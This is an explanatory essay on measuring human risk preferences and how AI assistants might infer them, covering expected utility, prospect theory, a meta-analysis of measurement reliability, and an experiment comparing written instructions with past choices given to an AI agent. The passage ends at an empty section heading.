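# How AI systems should infer and respect human risk preferences under changing circumstances

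## What a risk preference is and how it is measured

A risk preference is how much expected benefit a person will give up to avoid uncertainty or to take it on. Economists and psychologists have long tried to measure it, mostly to explain why people invest, insure, gamble or take drugs as they do. AI systems that act for people now also need to estimate how much risk a person wants, because software that invests someone's savings or drives their car takes risks that affect that person.

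*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both like Restaurant A, a new place that takes no reservations, more than twice as much as Restaurant B, a mediocre one that does. Both think the chance of getting a table at A is about 50%. Nate takes the chance on A, and Kate books B. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would have the same information about both, so it would have to send them to the same restaurant, and one of them would be unhappy.

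### Expected utility, certainty equivalents and risk premiums

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty assigns each outcome a utility, a number that represents how much the outcome is worth to the person. The value of a gamble is its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose dinner at A has a utility of 2.5, dinner at B a utility of 1, and no dinner a utility of 0. Trying for A then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, which is higher than B's. Kate chose B, so on these numbers either she chose wrongly or the theory leaves something out. Economists usually avoid this problem by inferring utilities from choices. If Kate books B, they conclude that her utility for B is more than half her utility for A. Applied to money, this method gives a curve showing a person's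 utility for each sum. If the curve flattens as the sums grow, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person will prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff.

The certainty equivalent and the risk premium both measure the size of that preference. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person values exactly as much as the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated it by having 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between a gamble and various sure sums. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the median certainty equivalent was $36. The risk premium is the gamble's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent, in this case $50 minus $36, or $14. The premium is positive for a risk-averse person, negative for a risk-seeking person, and zero for a risk-neutral person.

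Researchers often want a single number that carries over from one gamble to the next. The usual choice is the coefficient r in the formula for constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

When r = 0, the curve is a straight line and the person is risk neutral. A positive r means the person is risk averse, and a negative r means they are risk seeking. The formula does not work at r = 1, so the natural logarithm is used instead. For the even chance of $100, r = 0.5 gives a certainty equivalent of $25, and the students' $36 corresponds to an r of about 0.32. "Constant relative" means that the certainty equivalent grows in proportion to the prizes, so multiplying every prize by twenty also multiplies the certainty equivalent by twenty.

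### The Holt and Laury list

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) developed what became a standard way of estimating r. They gave people a list of ten rows, each with a pair of lotteries, and asked them to choose one lottery from each pair. Option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60 in every row, and Option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. Only the chance of the larger prize changes, from one in ten in the first row to certainty in the tenth. After all ten choices, the experimenters picked one row at random and played the chosen lottery for money.

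In row 1, Option A pays $1.17 more on average than Option B. The difference falls to $0.16 in row 4, and in row 5 Option B pays $0.18 more. A risk-neutral person therefore chooses A in the first four rows and then switches to B. People with slightly curved utility functions switch at the same row, so someone who makes these choices need not have an r of exactly zero. Choosing A in row 4 implies an r above −0.15, and choosing B in row 5 implies an r below 0.15.

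A more cautious person with r = 0.5 has utility proportional to the square root of the prize. In row 6, Option A gives this person an expected utility of 0.6√2.00 + 0.4√1.60 = 1.35, and Option B gives 0.6√3.85 + 0.4√0.10 = 1.30, so the person chooses A. In row 7, A gives 1.37 and B gives 1.47, so the person switches to B after six safe choices. Any r between 0.41 and 0.68 also produces six safe choices. By choosing A in rows 5 and 6, the person gives up $0.18 and $0.51 of average payoff, respectively, for a less variable result.

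Holt and Laury ran the list with the small prizes and with prizes twenty times larger, which were hypothetical in one version and paid in cash in another.

| Safe choices | Implied r | Small prizes, paid | 20 times larger, hypothetical | 20 times larger, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
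| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

With the small prizes, 66% of choice patterns were risk averse, 26% risk neutral and 8% risk seeking. With the large cash prizes, the shares were 81%, 13% and 6%. Of the 150 people who faced the large cash prizes, 84 were more cautious than they had been with the small ones and 20 were less cautious. Holt and Laury raised the prizes ninetyfold in a few sessions, and 6 of the 18 people in them refused any chance of ending up with the low prize of $9. *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* cites later experiments that also found that larger stakes make people more risk averse on this list.

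That does not fit the formula, since under constant relative risk aversion the switching row should not move when all the prizes grow by the same factor. Holt and Laury fitted a more flexible function in which relative risk aversion rises with the sum at stake, from about 0.3 at $2 to about 1.2 at $180. The function matched the averages well over the range they tested, but it gives a figure of about 18 at $10,000, which is hardly believable. An r measured with small sums is weak evidence about decisions over a pension, and a better-fitting curve does not fix this by itself.

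Curvature also has trouble explaining caution about small sums. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected utility maximiser who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, however large. Plenty of people would refuse the first bet, but very few would refuse the second if the prize were a billion dollars.

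### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that poses a deeper problem. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most people choose the certain $1 million in the first case and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

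No utility function over money is consistent with both choices. If the utility of winning nothing is set at zero, taking the certain million means that u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m), which simplifies to 0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m). Taking the 10% chance of $5 million in the second choice means that 0.10u($5m) > 0.11u($1m), which contradicts the first inequality.

How many people choose this way depends a good deal on how the experiment is designed. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reviews 81 experiments from 29 studies and calls the pattern fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and when the middle prize is close to the top one, and under some designs it reverses. Still, it is not limited to students choosing between hypothetical millions. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a version in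 which payoffs depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68% preferred a sure $25,000 to a gamble on $75,000. When the experimenters removed the same $25,000 from both options in the most likely case, 77% preferred the gamble. Expected utility rules out making both choices, but 53% did so. A system that serves many clients should expect some of them to choose this way, but should not assume that any particular client will.

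*Risk and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the philosopher Lara Buchak's 2013 book, lists three possible responses to these choices. The first is to call them irrational. The second is to redescribe the outcomes, so that "nothing" after passing up a guaranteed million becomes "nothing, plus regret", which makes the choices consistent with expected utility theory. The third, which Buchak favors, is to give up expected utility theory.

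### Two theories of probability weighting

Both of the best-known replacements let an outcome count for more or less than its probability. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, is a description of how people behave. In this theory people judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually where they stand now, and losses hurt more than equal gains please. Tversky and Kahneman's students wanted a possible gain of about $202 before they would accept an even chance of losing $100. The theory also bends the probabilities, by a formula with one adjustable number, γ:

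w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The students' median γ for gains was 0.61. At that value, a 5% chance counts as about 13%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 95% chance as 79%. The table compares the students' median certainty equivalents for a chance of winning $100 with those implied by the curve with r = 0.32, which matches the students' median at a 50% chance, and by prospect theory with the median parameter estimates.

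| Chance of $100 | Average payoff | Median certainty equivalent | Implied by r = 0.32 | Implied by prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | $1 | $10 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $13 | $25 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | $36 | $37 |
| 75% | $75 | $52 | $66 | $53 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | $93 | $77 |

Tversky and Kahneman fitted the theory to these same students, so the close match in the last column doesn't independently test it. The failure of the r column is more informative, because the same people were risk seeking about a long shot and risk averse about a near-certainty, and no single r can produce both. The pattern reversed for losses, where they mostly paid to avoid a small chance of a loss and gambled to escape a likely one. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

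The wording of a risk questionnaire can change people's answers by shifting their reference point. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman offered people a choice between two programmes against an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

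Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is a theory of what a rational person may do. She begins by objecting that expected utility confuses two reasons for caution. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of two coffee drinkers who would both take one cup over a coin flip between none and two. The first cannot tolerate more than one cup, while the second enjoys every cup equally but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. A curved utility function describes both drinkers the same way. An assistant that had recorded only this choice could not determine whether to bring a second cup when one was free.

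Buchak keeps utility for how much a person likes each outcome and adds a separate risk function, R, for how much weight the person gives to the better possibilities. For a gamble with two outcomes:

REU = u(worse) + R(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here p is the probability of the better outcome. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's R might be p². Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that wins 200 or loses 100. Its expected utility is −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50, but with R(p) = p² its value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the cautious person declines. The same function explains why Kate books B even though she shares all of Nate's tastes and beliefs. Her half chance of a table counts as a quarter, so A is worth only 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 to her. R(p) = p² is also consistent with the Allais choices if $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and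 3 times as much to the person as $1 million.

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that Buchak's theory is formally identical to one that the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982 as a description of behaviour. Buchak adds an argument that the weighting is reasonable: someone pursuing their ends has to give every possible improvement some weight, but that weight need not be proportional to the improvement's probability. Her critics reply that people who weight probabilities this way may make a plan and then refuse to carry it out, or turn down free information. This disagreement matters for an AI assistant, which must decide whether a user who weights probabilities is expressing a preference or making a mistake.

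### Beliefs, capacity and unknown odds

Several other things can make a person look cautious, and the simplest is a belief about the odds. If Kate had thought her chance of a table at A was 30%, the gamble's expected utility would have been 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, and she would have booked B without any aversion to risk. Better information would be the remedy. Telling the original Kate that the chance is one half would change nothing, since she already knew it.

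Risk capacity is how large a loss a person's circumstances let them bear, regardless of how much risk they want to take. Two investors may both have an r of 0.3 while one has ten years of salary in the bank and the other needs the money in their account for next month's rent. The second may be willing to gamble but unable to afford a loss. Capacity depends on income, debts, dependants and when the person will need the money, so a system can learn about it from records without asking people how they feel about risk. The Holt and Laury list doesn't measure capacity, because participants could not lose money.

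People also dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg's standard demonstration from 1961 uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black and yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn, and a correct bet on its color wins $100. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times, they choose the bet whose odds they know. The first choice suggests that they think black is less likely than red, while the second suggests that they think it is more likely. The curvature of utility cannot explain these choices, because every bet has the same prize.

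Familiarity can reverse this. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people would often rather bet on an event with vague odds in a field they know well than on a chance device with matching, clearly stated odds. An investor who avoids foreign shares might therefore accept the same amount of risk in an industry they had worked in.

### Stated and revealed preference

There are two broad ways to find out a person's risk preference, which *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) traces to separate research traditions. A stated preference is what people say they want. Researchers may ask them to place themselves on a scale from "not at all willing to take risks" to "very willing", or to say how likely they would be to go white-water rafting in the spring. Instructions to an AI assistant are also stated preferences. A revealed preference is what people's choices imply they want, whether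 they are choosing between lotteries in a laboratory or moving their savings. Sceptics dismiss self-reports because nothing depends on the answers, while critics of behavioural tasks object that results from one task do not carry over to another. The two kinds of measure often give different results for the same person.

Imagined choices fall somewhere in between, and they can mislead. Ninety-three people worked through Holt and Laury's list with the twentyfold prizes both hypothetically and for cash. With cash, 44 were more cautious, 7 were less cautious and 42 did not change. Tversky and Kahneman, who paid their students a flat fee, reported that in their experience tying payment to choices made little difference. However, most such experiments use small sums, and Holt and Laury found the gap with large ones.

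Real choices avoid that problem, but inferring a risk preference from them requires assumptions about the chooser's tastes, beliefs and mistakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine Pat, who reaches the airport three hours before a flight, and Matt, who arrives one hour before. Pat may be more averse to risk, expect longer queues, or not much mind sitting in airports. An assistant that booked Pat's taxis would need evidence beyond the arrival time to choose between these explanations.

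People make mistakes even in a task as simple as the list. In their first round with small prizes, 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 subjects switched to Option B and later went back to A, which no value of r can explain. One person, choosing hypothetically, took a certain $40 over a certain $77. Holt and Laury therefore assumed that people choose the better option only with some probability, which rises as the gap between the options widens, and estimated the amount of noise along with the risk preference. When they dropped the people who had gone back to A, the estimated noise fell and both of their risk aversion parameters rose. The shift was modest, but it shows that estimates of risk aversion depend partly on how much behaviour the analyst attributes to error.

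Measured risk preferences also depend on how the question is asked. Holt and Laury describe earlier experiments in which people asked a high price to sell a lottery ticket they owned but offered a low price to buy one they did not. Taken literally, the selling prices imply risk seeking and the buying prices imply risk aversion. The choice of method can also change who counts as risk averse. In *Measuring Risk Aversion Model Independently*, a method that assumes no particular utility function sorted people into more and less risk averse quite differently from the Holt and Laury list.

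## A comparison of 358 measures of risk preference

Two measures of risk preference may disagree about the same person because one or both scores contain a lot of error, because the person changed between measurements, or because the measures pick up different things. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled existing data in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* to find out how much each explanation matters. They found 33 panels with usable data, where a panel is a study that questions the same people repeatedly over months or years. They divided the panels by country into 57 samples, which covered 579,114 people and 358 measures in total.

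### Three kinds of measure

In self-descriptions, people state their preferences about risk, either in general or in one area of life. Behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst, are meant to reveal preferences. In frequency reports, people say how often they do something risky, for example how many alcoholic drinks they had in the past week. These reports fall between the other two because they concern real behaviour but rely on the person's own account of it.

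Bagaïni and colleagues also sorted the measures into 14 domains, such as driving, smoking and investment. Self-descriptions covered nine of these, and frequency reports covered eight. Tasks covered only four (investment, gambling, insurance and work), so the data contain no task about health. Only 1,674 of the 74,264 correlations used to study stability came from tasks.

### Reliability and change over time

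A test-retest correlation compares people's scores on a measure with their later scores on the same measure. It equals 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first score gives no information about the second. A shift that everyone shares does not lower it, so the correlation would still be 1 if every respondent became one point more cautious.

A correlation below 1 can come from error or from real change. To separate them, Bagaïni and colleagues fitted a model in which the correlation after t years is

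r(t) = rel × [1 − change × (1 − stab^t)]

Here "rel" is the measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. "Change" is the share of those reliable differences that can shift over time, and "stab" is how much of the shifting part carries over from one year to the next. Suppose that reliability is 0.6, that half of the reliable differences can change, and that "stab" is 0.8. The correlation between two tests is then 0.54 after one year and 0.40 after five, and it never falls below 0.30. The model can be used to separate error from real change because error lowers the correlation however soon the second test comes, while real change lowers it gradually.

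| Kind of measure | Reliability | 95% interval | Least reliable domain | Most reliable domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0.61 | 0.52–0.70 | Work, 0.52 | Recreation, 0.66 |
| Frequency report | 0.60 | 0.42–0.78 | Ethical conduct, 0.18 | Smoking, 0.91 |
| Task | 0.25 | 0.17–0.34 | Insurance, 0.21 | Investment, 0.33 |

On these estimates, about three quarters of the variation in task scores is noise. Tasks are this noisy even though most combine many choices, while most self-descriptions consist of a single question. Self-descriptions and frequency reports are somewhat less stable than the major personality traits, and tasks are less reliable than questionnaires about people's current feelings.

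The correlations fall substantially as the interval grows. They fall faster for self-descriptions and frequency reports than for tasks, which are less reliable to begin with. Self-descriptions and reports of drinking, smoking and drug use are more stable in middle age than in youth or old age. An answer a 20-year-old gave five years ago is therefore weaker evidence than one a 45-year-old gave at the same time. The stability of tasks does not vary noticeably with age.

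The figure of 0.25 may be too low for a carefully run laboratory task. *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in Risk-Aversion Tasks?* (Perez, Hollard and Vranceanu, 2021) analysed 16 datasets in which people did the same task twice in one session, including two that used the Holt and Laury list. Error made up about half the variance in all four types of task, which implies a reliability of about 0.5. Hardly anyone's risk preference changes within an hour or two, so noise is the most likely explanation for the differences between the two attempts.

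### How far one score should move an estimate

Reliability determines how seriously to take an unusual score. The standard correction, known as Kelley's formula, is

estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

Suppose people make five safe choices on average on the Holt and Laury list, and one person makes nine. With a reliability of 0.25, the best estimate of that person's underlying score is 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 6. With a reliability of 0.5, the estimate is 7. Many who score nine are moderately cautious people whose errors made them look more cautious than they are, and most would score closer to the average on a second attempt.

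Averaging several tasks gives a more reliable measure than using one. If the errors are independent, the average of n tasks, each with a reliability of 0.25, has a reliability of 0.25n / (1 + 0.25(n − 1)). Five tasks give about 0.63, roughly the same as one self-description. Twelve give 0.80, which *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites as a benchmark for a dependable measure. Repetition helps less if the person misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time, because the errors are then not independent.

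AI systems do not seem to make this correction by themselves. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) asked seven large language models what share of a household's financial assets should be in stocks. The 800 real profiles came from an American panel that asked people the same four-level question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009. Across the panel, 41% of people changed their answer, and the test-retest correlation was 0.47. Each model received each profile with the 2007 answer and with the 2009 answer. Where the answers differed, the recommended share changed by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt changed it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

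Age, income, wealth and education already predict about 21% of the variation in the answers, so Kelley's formula needs an adjustment. An adviser should start from the answer that these facts predict and move about a third of the way towards the client's answer, since (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33. Most of the models instead reacted about as strongly as when told that the answer was very reliable. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that a proper discount would shrink the swings by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3.

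Shrinkage by Kelley's formula reduces the average error over many clients, but it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one for a person whose preference really is extreme. When the prompt warned that the answer was noisy, clients who had said they would take no financial risk at all were advised to hold 22% in stocks, up from 4%. Some of them presumably meant what they said. Asking again works better where the system can do it. In a scripted test, one clarifying question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client then corrected the answer, and the advice still changed when the client confirmed a real change.

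### Agreement between measures

A measure can be reliable without capturing what it is meant to measure, so Bagaïni and colleagues also compared different measures taken by the same people at the same time. The average correlation between measures was 0.17.

Noise alone would keep this figure well below 1. If each score is a true value plus independent error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

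A typical self-description has a reliability of 0.61, and a typical task has a reliability of 0.25. Even if they measured exactly the same preference, noise would reduce the correlation between their scores from 1 to √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39. That is below 0.5, the minimum correlation between measures of the same trait under a common rule of thumb.

The table applies this formula to the average correlations that Bagaïni and colleagues report. The ceilings use average reliabilities, so the last column is only a rough guide.

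| Pair of measures | Average correlation | Ceiling from noise | Share of ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two self-descriptions | 0.41 | 0.61 | 67% |
| Two frequency reports | 0.21 | 0.60 | 35% |
| Two tasks | 0.20 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Self-description and task | 0.15 | 0.39 | 38% |
| Self-description and frequency report | 0.06 | 0.60 | 10% |
| Frequency report and task | 0.02 | 0.39 | 5% |

Tasks agree with one another almost as well as their noise allows, but nearly all of them involve gambles over money, so this agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The weak correlation between self-descriptions and frequency reports is more informative, because both kinds of measure are fairly reliable and noise cannot explain it. In a separate analysis, Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement between measures. Whether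 the two measures concerned the same domain explained 11.2%, and whether they were of the same kind explained 7.5%.

Part of the low agreement comes from averaging over mismatched pairs of measures, such as willingness to take social risks and number of cigarettes smoked. How often people report taking a risk also depends on much besides preference. Someone without a car has little opportunity to drive dangerously, and someone addicted to nicotine may smoke every day while disliking the risk.

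### One trait or several

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, had 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 complete 39 measures in a day-long session in Basel or Berlin. The measures were 22 self-descriptions, 9 task scores and 8 frequency reports. The researchers then looked for a general factor, a single underlying score that would help explain a person's results on many measures, as general intelligence helps explain results on different mental tests. They also allowed for narrower factors.

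They found a general factor, R, and seven narrower ones. Six concerned health, finance, recreation, impulsivity, traffic and work, and the seventh was common to several lottery tasks. Together the eight factors explained 31% of the variation in scores, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. Similar models of intelligence explain about 50%. R was very stable. Among 109 people who repeated the whole set six months later, its test-retest correlation was 0.85, compared with averages of 0.68 for self-descriptions, 0.65 for frequency reports and 0.46 for tasks. But R explained little or none of the variation in the tasks. When the researchers ranked people separately on each task, the rankings agreed little better than random rankings.

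These results could mean that people have a single general risk preference, plus some domain-specific leanings, and that tasks measure the general preference badly. They could also mean that people have several distinct preferences, and that a lottery task captures at most the one that governs small gambles with stated odds. A sceptic could argue that R may reflect a consistent self-image more than a consistent preference, since more than half of the 39 measures were self-descriptions. Frey and colleagues respond with evidence from research on impulsivity, where people's self-descriptions correlate at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who know them, compared with only about 0.1 for task scores.

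Economists who favour tasks reply that the main problem is noise, which can be reduced. *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) develops a method that takes two measurements of the same preference and uses what they share to correct for the error in each. Applied to 819 students, the method raised the correlations between four measures from 0.13–0.47 to 0.19–0.71. Ignoring error can also bias the estimates themselves. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (2025) calculates that, on one common but complex task, ignoring inattention biases estimated risk aversion by 50% for the median person.

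Noise can even make stable preferences look contradictory. Suppose someone slightly prefers a safe option. They pick it 55% of the time when choosing directly, but value it more highly 90% of the time when asked what each option is worth to them, because the second method is less noisy. A researcher comparing the two percentages would wrongly conclude that the person's preference had changed. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 747 experiments, allowing for this effect, and found that 80–90% were compatible with stable preferences.

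However, better data do not fully support the noise explanation. O'Donoghue and colleagues also had data linking each person's choices to their own valuations, which allow a stricter test. Assuming that preferences and noise are both normally distributed, the test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data. Choices looked more cautious than valuations in roughly half the groupings and less cautious in the other half, so no simple adjustment would reconcile the two.

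In *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (2023), Bokern, Linde and colleagues applied the two-measurement correction to data from 4,282 Dutch adults. Correlations between tasks rose from 0.20–0.45 to 0.30–0.88, as the noise explanation predicts. Correlations between tasks and self-descriptions rose only from 0.09–0.26 to 0.11–0.39. If tasks and self-descriptions measured the same preference, their corrected correlations should have been close to 1.

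The Dutch study also compared the scores with seven kinds of real behaviour, most of them taken from official records of savings, investments, debt and self-employment. Each self-description was related to at least six of these, while no task was related to more than three, even after the correction. A one-standard-deviation increase in willingness to take financial risks (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) was associated with an 11-percentage-point higher chance of holding investments. This supports self-descriptions more strongly than their agreement with one another does, because a flattering self-image would not produce investments in official records.

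Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2025), in *External Validity of Risk Elicitation*, tried collecting more data. For two weeks, 161 people did tasks and questionnaires on alternate days, and each evening they listed in a diary the risks they had taken or avoided. Averaging over the repeated tests made the scores far more reliable, but only slightly improved the agreement between measures and the link to the diaries. According to *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?*, fitting a more elaborate model of choice, prospect theory, did not make people's results more consistent from one task to another.

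Noise therefore explains why tasks disagree with one another, but not most of the gap between tasks and other measures. The evidence fits a general willingness to take risks, visible mainly in self-descriptions, combined with substantial differences between domains. *Risk preferences and field behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) suggests that risk aversion may also be too narrow a concept. The study measures other preferences too, including temperance, the wish to avoid facing two independent risks at once. Two people with the same r could differ in temperance, and a standard lottery list would not detect the difference.

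### Carrying a score into another domain

An AI system will often have evidence from one domain and a decision to make in another. A health assistant might have a user's results on a gambling task and need to know whether the user would accept a risky operation for a chance of a better recovery. The best simple prediction of one score from another is the first score multiplied by their correlation, when both are measured in standard deviations from the average. The average correlation between tasks and self-descriptions is 0.15, so a user whose task score is two standard deviations above average would be predicted to have a self-description only 0.3 above average. The range of plausible answers is about 1% narrower than it would be without the task score. The correlation between gambling tasks and health decisions may differ, but it would have to be much higher for the task score to be useful.

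A more precise task may not solve this. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports two choice tasks that were highly reliable and stable over time. Their results correlated well with people's financial decisions but were largely unrelated to decisions in other domains. A system could therefore predict a user's lottery choices well and still have very little evidence about which treatment they would choose.

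A self-description from another domain is a better starting point. The average correlation between two self-descriptions is 0.41, so a score two standard deviations above average on one predicts a score about 0.8 standard deviations above average on the other. Most of the uncertainty remains. A person who describes themselves as bold with money is somewhat more likely than average to be bold about surgery, but many are not.

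Records of risky habits need care because they can look like the best evidence of risk preference. Reported smoking has a reliability of 0.91, the highest of any domain in the meta-analysis, but some of that stability comes from addiction. A health assistant could be badly wrong if it took a long smoking history as a sign that a patient would accept a dangerous operation. It would do better to ask about the operation itself, and to ask again if the answer is surprising and the decision is hard to reverse.

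## An experiment: describing a risk preference to an AI, or showing it past choices

People who want an AI agent to take risks for them can describe their risk preference in words or show it their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods in an online experiment with 267 American adults. To illustrate how words can fail, they describe a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover because the traveller never thought to rule that out.

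### The design

Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. For every lottery, the screen showed the average payment, how much the payment varied, the smallest and largest payments, and the chance of the largest. Participants then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their 13 choices as they wrote. Next, they decided whether an agent acting for them should receive their choices or their instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

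For each participant, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's language model. One agent received the participant's 13 earlier choices and the other the participant's written instructions. Each agent predicted the 13 new choices, and its match rate is the share it predicted correctly. Participants did not know about this comparison when they made the new choices, so they had no reason to choose in line with what they had written.

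Participants had a reason to write useful instructions, because an agent's decisions could determine their bonus. Each participant made one set of decisions about the new lotteries, and agents made three more for them. The experimenters then randomly picked one of the four sets and played one lottery from it for money. Participants earned $12 on average, including $5 for finishing.

Each set of 13 pairs contained two easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, and five hard ones, where the averages were close or the lotteries had more possible outcomes. The other six tested for patterns like those in the Allais choices. For example, one question offered a sure prize or an 80% chance of a larger one, and a related question offered a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the larger. The second question divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so expected utility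 theory requires choosing the same prize in both. Many people take the sure prize in the first but try for the larger prize in the second.

### The results

| Basis for the prediction | Match rate | Correct out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% | 8.5 |
| Two easy choices | 68% | 8.8 |
| The person's written instructions | 71% | 9.2 |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% | 9.5 |
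| All 13 earlier choices | 74% | 9.6 |
| Economic model with one risk parameter | 75% | 9.8 |

The agent that saw past choices did better than the agent that read instructions. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a question per person. The agent that saw choices scored higher in all three groups of questions, with 99% against 95% on the easy ones, 70% against 66% on the Allais-type ones, and 69% against 66% on the hard ones. An agent that knew nothing about the person got 65% right overall, because people often agree about which lottery is better. Seeing choices improved on that by nine points, and reading instructions by six.

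The economic model estimated each person's r from the same 13 choices, allowing for random error. Its match rate was statistically indistinguishable from the agent's, but the two methods gave the same prediction 80% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so whenever the methods disagreed, exactly one was right. Two methods with the same evidence and about the same accuracy could therefore make different decisions for a user on two or three lotteries out of 13.

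A perfect score was probably impossible, because people do not always choose the same way twice. If someone picks their preferred option 80% of the time, even perfect knowledge of their preference would predict only 80% of their choices. Ellis and Huang did not repeat any questions, so they could not calculate this limit. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews research on "digital twins", which are language models set up to answer as a particular person would. In a dataset of 2,058 Americans, twins predicted about 72% of answers correctly. This was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, which implies that people matched themselves about 82% of the time. If the limit was similar for the lotteries, 74% was closer to the best possible score than a comparison with 100% suggests.

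Showing the AI two past choices was enough to match the written instructions, if both came from the hard questions or both came from the Allais-type questions. Two choices from the easy questions were not enough, because nearly everyone answers those the same way. Each further choice helped, but less than the one before.

### Why the instructions did worse

Ellis and Huang gave Claude each participant's 13 choices, along with the information and directions the participant had received, and asked it to write instructions. A new agent that read these instructions reached 73%, which was significantly better than with the participant's own text and not significantly different from the result with the choices. Written language can therefore carry most of the useful information in the choices, but the participants' texts did not.

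Participants wrote 239 characters on average, or a couple of sentences, while Claude wrote 1,546. "Highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in the participants' instructions, and "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's. The two sets of predictions agreed more often when a participant's text was closer in meaning to Claude's, but this similarity explained only about 2% of the variation in agreement.

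Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. The results fit that explanation, but people may also not know their preferences, or may have been unwilling to write a long text for a small bonus. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to a designer because a better form would help someone who lacks the words but not someone who has never thought about the question.

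Having an AI write the description does not reliably help either. Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and its descriptions produced a match rate of 71%, no better than the participants' own. When GPT-5.4 read Claude's descriptions instead, the match rate was 74%.

### Who gained from showing choices

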